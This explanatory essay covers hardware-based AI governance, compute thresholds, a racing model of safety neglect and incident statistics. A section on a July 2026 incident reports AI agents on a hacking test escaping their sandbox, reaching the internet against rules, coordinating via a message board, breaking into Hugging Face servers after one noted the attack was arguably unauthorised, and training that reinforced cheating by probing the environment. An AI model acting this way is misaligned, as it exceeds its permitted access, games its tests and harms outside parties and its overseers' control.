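# Hardware and software controls against harmful AI development

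## What there is to govern: chips, training and deployment

Back-end governance of artificial intelligence means rules built into, or checked through, the chips, data centres, training systems and serving software on which AI runs. It differs from policing what individual users do with a finished product. The phrase is not an established term. Researchers more often use "compute governance" for rules about processing power and "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for devices in or beside the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty such mechanisms by readiness, from some that cloud companies could use today to some that exist only as concepts.

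All these rules govern models. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. During training, a program repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the wanted output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Compute is the processing work this takes, or the hardware that supplies it.

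Computing work is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total work in a training run is measured in FLOP, which is different from the speed of a cluster of chips, measured in FLOP per second. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second needs a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26. Lawmakers have set totals, known as compute thresholds, above which legal duties apply.

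### From the chip factory to the user

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, largely rent their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it.

AI models are trained and run on AI chips, which are specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100. Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, but other firms make them. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), Nvidia's annual report lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as its foundries, or contract chip factories, along with three memory suppliers and the contractors Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet. The foundry makes the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates. The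 most advanced dies require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. TSMC then places the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin silicon wiring layer, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip.

A handful of manufacturers, and the governments that can regulate them, control this stage. An inspector could learn from commercial records (orders, production counts and invoices) how many chips exist and who first bought them, but not how the chips are eventually used.

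Contractors next mount the chips on boards and the boards in racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that this part of the supply chain is harder to trace because it involves so many components. A data-centre operator installs the racks and from then on can physically switch them off. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

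A large data centre shows up in building permits, company documents and satellite images, but chip resales leave much less evidence. In late 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who held an AI chip once it had left the country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to gauge how many chips can be traced. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to an owning company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. It had identified the building for only 15% of the chips, though that search was limited to large sites.

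The developer rents several thousand of these chips from a cloud operator to train the model, and the two share control of the run. The developer decides on the code and data and holds the weights as they form, while the operator can end the run by cutting the network or the power. The operator also records the type and number of chips, the hours of use, how the customer connected the chips and how much electricity they drew. Ansari describes how providers use this information for billing and to catch fraud. They can collect it without seeing the customer's code or data. The developer's own logs contain a fuller account of the run, but outsiders see them only if the developer chooses to share them or the law compels it.

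Firmware is the low-level software that runs beneath the developer's code, starting a chip and governing its basic operation. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that some controls may need only a firmware or driver update, not a new chip design. Such an update could build on features like Secure Boot, which makes a device refuse to start software that lacks a valid signature. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner who wants to falsify them, because they can be accessed through firmware.

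After the main training run, the developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, chosen material, such as sample answers or people's ratings of its replies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such improvements take much less compute than the first training, though this describes models of that period and may not hold for later ones. The developer also tests the model during this stage. Hardware records reveal little about this work. A cloud bill lists chip-hours, and an hour spent checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack looks much like an hour spent training it to sell products. Only the developer's own files show whether it tested for dangerous abilities and what it did about the results.

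The final training run is also a smaller part of AI development than its prominence suggests. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of the models it released.

The last stage is deployment. The developer copies the weights onto many chips and runs serving software that receives a user's request, checks the account, passes the request through the model, returns the answer and counts the usage for billing. Each pass through the finished model is called inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. The developer has the most control over how the model is used at this stage, and can keep the most detailed record of that use. It loses both if it publishes the weights, because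 anyone can then download, run and alter the open-weight model, and the developer's logs don't cover what happens after the download.

Because training and inference can run on the same chips, a regulator who wants to restrict only one has to tell them apart. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for chip-monitoring mechanisms that can do this and withstand attacks by states. It finds only early work on such mechanisms.

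### Why hardware is a convenient point of control

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through its hardware: large-scale use is detectable, owners can keep others from using their chips, compute is easy to quantify, and few firms make the equipment.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they use so much electricity. A standard box of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. OpenAI's whole fleet reached about 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to company figures reported by Epoch AI. Detection quickly gets harder as clusters shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellite surveillance reliable above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and doubtful below. Ansari cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That is an average of 150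 kilowatts, less than a sixtieth of the satellite limit. Finding a data centre does not establish that it is training a model, since most data centres also host work unrelated to AI.

Exclusion is possible because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. While one customer is using that capacity, another cannot, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Algorithms and weights can be copied, so once either is public, withdrawing the original does nothing about the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Training a model takes an enormous cluster, but a single copy may run on a few dozen chips, so someone who steals or downloads the weights skips the stage that is easiest to detect.

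As for quantity, an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nothing comparable exists for the skill of a research team. Sastry and colleagues graded the inputs to AI, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
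| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The trained model is rated "high" for concentration because few organisations work at the frontier, and that concentration helps a regulator only while those organisations keep the weights private.

Concentration is the only property with good numbers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the supply chain, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, which is what a single firm with 90% of the market contributes. High-bandwidth memory scores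 4,174, as a market split equally between two or three firms would. The cloud scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal firms, and the use of frontier models scores near 1,150.

The firms that are easiest to regulate are furthest from the conduct regulators want to control. TSMC could help a government count nearly every advanced AI chip, but it can't observe a developer's safety tests. The people who can observe them work further down the supply chain, where there are more firms to regulate and more ways to move between them.

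Some parts of the chain also suit monitoring better than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. An inspector would therefore see mostly AI chips at a CoWoS packaging plant, but mostly other products at an advanced foundry. Rules aimed at these chips need not affect ordinary electronics. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues quote.

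It is uncertain how long the concentration will last. Ansari warns that the window in which it makes hardware controls practicable is narrowing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that China has an emerging domestic supply chain but still treats monitoring of production as quite feasible. Market figures for 2026 show little dispersal so far. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while the share of China's SMIC rose from 5.1% to 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). These shares cover chips of every kind, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

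### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Proposals for hardware controls often conflate three jobs that Ansari distinguishes. One is monitoring, which means seeing what is going on. Data centres have electricity meters, as homes do. A reading can suggest that a large computation is under way, but without other signals it cannot show whether the computation is training a model or simulating the climate.

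Verification means proving that a particular claim is true. Many video games rely on a small security chip in the player's computer, called the trusted platform module, to guard against cheating. The module can sign a statement about the software the computer has started, and the game company can check the signature without searching the player's files. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation. It proves only the claim it covers, so a player with approved software may still be cheating in some other way.

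Enforcement means preventing or stopping something, or penalising it afterwards. An iPhone, for example, blocks unauthorised applications even if no one at Apple is monitoring it. CNAS cites the phone and the game module as evidence that hardware checks are already ordinary commercial technology. It adds that commercial versions rarely have to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the device, and that governments and industry would have to harden them considerably before relying on them.

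Controls need that hardening against owners who want to defeat them. Another developer might buy its chips openly, keep them where it said it would, pay its cloud bills and report its training compute correctly. The meter, the signature and the licence would reveal nothing wrong. But the developer might still rush a model through testing because a rival is about to release one, and put something dangerous into the hands of millions of people without meaning any harm. Sastry and colleagues hope that compute can help enforce rules against "reckless or malicious development", but a device that stops a malicious developer may do nothing about a reckless one.

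## Are careless developers the main source of risk?

Smuggled chips and falsified counters are the work of owners who want to defeat a control. On another view such owners are the smaller danger, and most of the risk comes from developers who mean no harm. The argument runs:

- Most developers able to build a dangerous AI system do not want a catastrophe.
- A developer can cause one through neglect alone.
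- Competition makes neglect common.
- Therefore most of the expected harm from AI development comes from neglect.

Expected harm means the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the ways it could happen.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises cover how many developers are careless and what carelessness can do, but not how likely each kind of developer is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose twenty developers could build a dangerous system. Nineteen are careless, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one is malicious, with a 30% chance. The nineteen would cause 0.19 catastrophes a year on average and the malicious one 0.30. If the malicious developer's chance were 10%, the careless ones would be the larger danger. So the conclusion holds only if malicious developers are rare or incompetent enough that the careless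 ones pose more risk in total, and nobody has good figures for that.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, compare recklessness with malice and make the more modest claim that it "can be equally dangerous." They imagine a research team that publishes an AI system with biological research skills because it hopes to save lives. The team's good intentions would not stop someone else from using the system to make a weapon, if the system can be used that way. Other teams may have judged publication too risky, but one team's decision to publish is enough to create the danger.

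The premise that developers don't want a catastrophe is the easiest to accept. The firms that can afford to train a leading model have customers and shareholders who would suffer in one. But this is an inference from incentives, and it fits companies better than governments. A state that builds an AI weapon intends to harm its enemies, possibly lawfully, but doesn't want a catastrophe, so it is neither careless nor malicious in the ordinary sense.

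Neglect is a well-established cause of disasters outside AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, all at organisations that employed experts and wanted no accident. None of these disasters came near the extinction-level outcomes that the researchers worry about, so the examples support the premise only for smaller harms. As an example of malice, the researchers cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world but fell short of that aim. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured 5,800.

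Michael Nielsen disputes the whole approach in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on why experts disagree about artificial superintelligence. He argues that the basic danger is the power such a system would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not the system escapes its makers' control. If he is right, a developer could test its system thoroughly and keep it under control, yet the knowledge the system produced could still reach someone who wanted to do harm. Much of the risk would therefore remain even if no developer were careless. A defender of the careless-developer view might answer that spreading such knowledge is careless. That reply saves the claim by broadening the meaning of "careless", so the claim rules out less.

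### Ignorance, haste, recklessness and malice

"Careless" covers several states of mind, including ignorance, where a developer does not know that a system is dangerous and has not checked. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a program that Arkansas used to set hours of home care for people with disabilities. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. Beneficiaries complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

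Some developers leave no record of having looked for risks. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards, the information sheets that developers publish with their models, from Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Only 14% of the cards had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer hadn't filled in the template. That left 9,668 cards, or 2% of the total, with real content about risk. A blank section doesn't prove negligence, because many of the models are probably variants of well-known ones and pose little danger of their own, but the results suggest that developers don't routinely write down the risks.

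A developer acting in haste knows that more testing would be worthwhile but skips it because a rival is close. It might sincerely prefer that everyone slow down, and might even say so in public while continuing at the same speed.

A knowingly reckless developer foresees a serious harm and accepts the risk. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish this from milder faults. Hoffmann reports that American road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Whether the manufacturers were ignorant or reckless depends on what their engineers knew, which crash reports do not usually include.

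Malice is easier to recognize than carelessness, at least when a product's only purpose is harmful. Someone who develops an app to make nude images of people without their consent intends the harm it causes.

Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum but has to divide it in two for the purpose of counting. She lists three intentional mechanisms. In harm by design, the developer builds a system to do harm, and in misuse only the user intends it. The remaining one is an attack on somebody else's AI system. Her unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because somebody put it in an unsuitable place. Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field by cause and look ahead to catastrophes, while Hoffmann works backwards from harm that has occurred. The two schemes line up only roughly:

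| Hendrycks and colleagues | Their label for the cause | Nearest mechanisms in Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Harm by design, misuse, attacks on AI systems |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | None |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | AI failures, failures of human oversight, integration harm |
| Rogue AI | Internal | AI failures, in part |

Competition has no counterpart because Hoffmann looks for a chain of events from an AI system's behaviour to an injury, and competition acts before that chain begins. It might explain why a company skipped a test, but the incident report will start with the fault that the test would have caught. Competition could therefore contribute to a large share of recorded harm without being counted as a cause.

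Someone other than a careless developer may also be responsible for "unintentional" harm. A voice-recognition system flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for immigrants to Britain as suspicious. Human reviewers nevertheless confirmed more than half of them as invalid, and the government cancelled visas. The software was plainly bad, but the testing company and the government were also wrong to act on its results. In Chicago, the police installed a gunshot detector that sent officers out about 70 times a day, and they became slower to respond to emergency calls. Any fault there lay mostly with the police department that bought the system.

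### How a race makes neglect rational

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competition could push developers to neglect safety, even when all of them would rather avoid a disaster. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

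A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 1 − 0.9²/2, or 59.5%, and its expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. If the other team then lowers its safety to 0.9 too, each again wins half the time, but with an expected value of only 0.45. Either team can then raise its expected value by lowering its safety to 0.8.

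Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that went on to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe.

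The general rule comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway. With n teams, these are one in n races, so the loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to the limit of 1. With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Each team now has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, while a cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as before.

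Information makes matters worse. Suppose that each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams and full enmity, the equilibrium is to set safety at half of one's capability, so a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to stay in the race. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. A team that is 0.1 ahead sets its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90% chance of disaster. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

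| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Even in this model, competition does not always lead teams to neglect safety. Two moderately hostile teams that know nothing of each other's strength take no risks. Greater differences in skill also make disaster less likely. If μ is 2, so that skill matters more relative to risk-taking, two fully hostile teams have a 0%, 33% or 42% chance of disaster, depending on how much they know. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

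The result about information complicates hardware governance, because a register of who owns which chips also indicates who is ahead. A regulator could partly avoid this by keeping the figures confidential. However, Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, though the teams in the model can't make binding ones. Such an agreement would be easier to keep if each side could check the other's precautions. The model examines only the effects of knowing a rival's capability, not its safety level.

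The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model assumes that skimping on safety can cause a disaster, so it can't be evidence that it does. It also allows only one winner and leaves out courts, insurers and customers, any of which might make caution advantageous. Its teams know exactly how much risk they are running and are reckless under pressure, whereas the Arkansas agency hadn't looked. The model does show that a race can end in disaster half the time even if no team wants one or misunderstands the danger.

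### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and looked for the answers outside the test environment. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to released models because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It relied on isolated virtual computers to contain the agents, but the isolation failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

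No person directed the attack, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts on record. A Hugging Face employee who worked on that company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". So malice on the developer's part is out of the question. The case for neglect rests on what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
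|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff took it offline and began repairs |
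| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and then connected it with Hugging Face |

The decision on 27 June to continue the test is the hardest to excuse, because responders had already found that agents were communicating through a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. The restart on 7 July looks more like an organisational failure. OpenAI states that the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen signs of it six weeks earlier.

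The choice of tasks was also questionable. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. One cause OpenAI lists is that the agents had no safe way to give up. In a later review, it also found that attempts to cheat by probing the computing environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced them. It has since announced stronger isolation and closer monitoring of its research systems.

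How negligent OpenAI was is open to dispute. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. It defends the original controls as a balance between security and usefulness, given what it then understood of the threat. This defence has some merit, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and a developer can hardly be blamed for leaving those unrepaired. The defence is weaker when applied to the decision to continue after an alert.

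METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. An outside analysis might have settled the point, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period starts on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the sighting in May and the decision in June, the two episodes that bear most directly on negligence.

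The incident is good evidence that a developer can harm outsiders unintentionally. It is weaker evidence about competition, since OpenAI does not attribute the restart to pressure from a rival in its account. Carelessness doesn't fully describe the incident either, because one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, and the attack continued anyway. The case fits both the organisational risk and rogue AI categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues, because either stronger containment or better-behaved agents would have prevented it. The harm was far from catastrophic, since the intruders obtained limited private data and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers.

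### What the incident counts show

Most statistics about harm from AI come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection built from press reports. Two studies of it seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism, and she concludes that most incidents are unintentional. In another 48, somebody clearly intended harm, but she could not tell whether a developer had built the system to cause it or a user had misused an ordinary system. Apart from the few cases she could confirm, any malicious developers in the sample would be among these 48, so their total number cannot be determined from the database.

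Rao and colleagues classified 869 incidents and report that malicious use and misinformation together form the largest share. They used a language model to do the sorting, ran it three times on each incident, and kept the categories that came up at least twice. Their figures are:

| Category | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 24% |
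| Malicious use | 22% |
| Misinformation | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% |

Discrimination and system failures, which are mostly unintentional, make up 51%, while malicious use and misinformation together make up 35%. Counting misinformation as malice is also doubtful, because a model can produce false statements without anyone intending harm. Malicious use alone ranks third. The two studies' findings therefore differ less than their summaries do, and neither supports the view that malice causes most recorded harm.

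Deliberate misuse is still common. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' count, including a case in which criminals used faked videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT in attacks on sectors including defence and cryptocurrency. Developers seem poorly prepared for malicious use, which makes up only 4% of the risks they mention in model cards but 22% of the harms in the database. Failing to foresee an obvious misuse is also a kind of neglect, so it is hard to classify such cases as either malice or carelessness.

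Several features of the data limit what anyone can conclude from it. Journalists prefer striking stories, so Hoffmann suspects that the database contains too many cases of deliberate misuse and too few of quiet harm. Her method biases the results in the opposite direction, because she assumed that harm was unintentional when the developer's intention was unclear. The people with bad intentions in these reports are also often users rather than developers. If a fraudster fakes a voice with a commercial product, that is weak evidence about the motives of the company that made it.

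Hoffmann also found that harm has so far correlated only weakly with a system's capability. Many of her examples involve small programs built for one task, such as scoring defendants or scheduling shifts, and controls on large clusters of AI chips would not have affected them. If careless use of such software were the whole problem, most compute governance would be misdirected. The argument for compute governance depends on harms that are not yet in the database.

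### Why counts do not settle the question

A thousand incidents in a year that cost $1 million each would cost $1 billion in total. A single disaster that would cost $100 billion, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening in a given year, has the same expected annual cost. The thousand incidents would fill the database, but the disaster would most likely be missing from it, so the database would not show whether carelessness or malice would cause such a disaster.

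A clean record is weak evidence too. Even if an AI catastrophe had a constant 26% chance of happening each year, there would be a 5% chance of ten years without one. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only very high yearly probabilities, and even that assumes the danger was the same every year, which it plainly wasn't, given how quickly the systems have changed. In Rao and colleagues' data, which ends in January 2025, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of recorded harms. Someone who relied on that figure would not have expected the events of July 2026.

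With no record to study, researchers have turned to expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey led by MIT, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. According to TechTarget, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if things go on as they are. Both sides of the argument can find support in the answers, since the most worrying categories included competitive pressure that leads to unsafe deployment as well as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. When the experts assumed better precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks but not competitive pressure. This may mean that they consider haste easier to fix than deliberate misuse.

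The answers are better read as a ranking than as probabilities. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the implied probability is lower, and $100 billion is a modest sum for the world economy, but the numbers still deserve some suspicion.

Whether carelessness or malice is the greater risk also depends on who has access to capable AI. As long as only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems and they keep the weights private, the claim that careless developers are the main source of risk is plausible for harm that those companies cause directly. Few people could be malicious developers at that level, and the Hugging Face case shows that a leading laboratory can lose control of its agents without anyone intending it. The claim is less plausible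 for harm from AI as a whole, because the number of potential attackers grows as dangerous abilities become easier to obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistance to multiply the number of people with the necessary skills.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights can put it in the hands of malicious people within a day. If a million people download the model and one in 100,000 of them wants to kill, ten would-be killers have it. The developer may have published it out of ignorance or in a hurry to match a competitor. If one of the ten succeeds, the case will probably appear in the incident database as malicious use, even if the developer's carelessness contributed.

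## Compute thresholds and checks by cloud providers

Training a leading AI model takes months and tens of thousands of chips, which gives regulators time to notice the training run and reach a careless developer before release. Lawmakers have tried to use that time by setting compute thresholds. The developer of a model above the threshold, and sometimes the company that rents out the chips, takes on duties that smaller developers don't have, although the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

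### Estimating the size of a training run

A developer can estimate its training compute, C, from the design of the model. It multiplies the number of weights, N, by the number of tokens in the training data, D, and then by six. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words into which a program divides text.)

C ≈ 6 × N × D

To process one token, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes two operations per weight. During training, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Inference doesn't adjust the weights, so it takes only about two operations per weight for each token the model reads or writes.

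Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, so N should include only those weights. If a model uses a twentieth of its weights on each token, counting all of them would overstate its compute twentyfold.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100's peak is close to 10^15 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.9 million chip-days, which is roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. A cloud provider would bill this run as 69 million chip-hours. The eight-chip servers that hold the H100s would draw about 37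 megawatts, not counting cooling.

An auditor who could see both the developer's files and the provider's bills could compare the two estimates. The provider alone can't be as precise, because it usually doesn't know the utilisation. If it has billed a customer for 70 million H100-hours, the total is 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, so the provider could not tell whether the customer had crossed a threshold of 10^26. The estimate also depends on the number format. Chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit can reach the same FLOP total in about half the chip-hours.

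### What a threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. As Ansari explains, the developer must then assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to every general-purpose model. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

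President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large clusters to report those as well. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s, and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order still showed that this kind of reporting is feasible, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if developers wanted to deceive the government.

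Two large states have since adopted the order's figure:

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed for 100 days | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Report training runs and safety tests to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
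| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

California's law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It also counts compute from later fine-tuning toward a model's total, so a developer can't stay below the compute threshold by labeling the last part of a training run as fine-tuning.

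All these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check them. Britain has no threshold and tests models by agreement with their developers. Self-reporting can work for a careless but honest developer, which has little reason to lie about its compute and may run a test it would otherwise have skipped because it has a duty to assess risks. That duty has no effect on a developer that hides its training run.

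Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold that matches the leading models when it is set will be a tenth of what leading models use about 20 months later. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026, when Ansari described a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

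### What a cloud provider can check

If a developer lies about its compute but rents its chips, the provider still knows a good deal. Customer checks start with identity. As Ansari describes them, the provider would establish who the customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the chips for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The provider would have only the customer's word for the purpose, but it could run these checks on every large customer before any of them approached a compute threshold.

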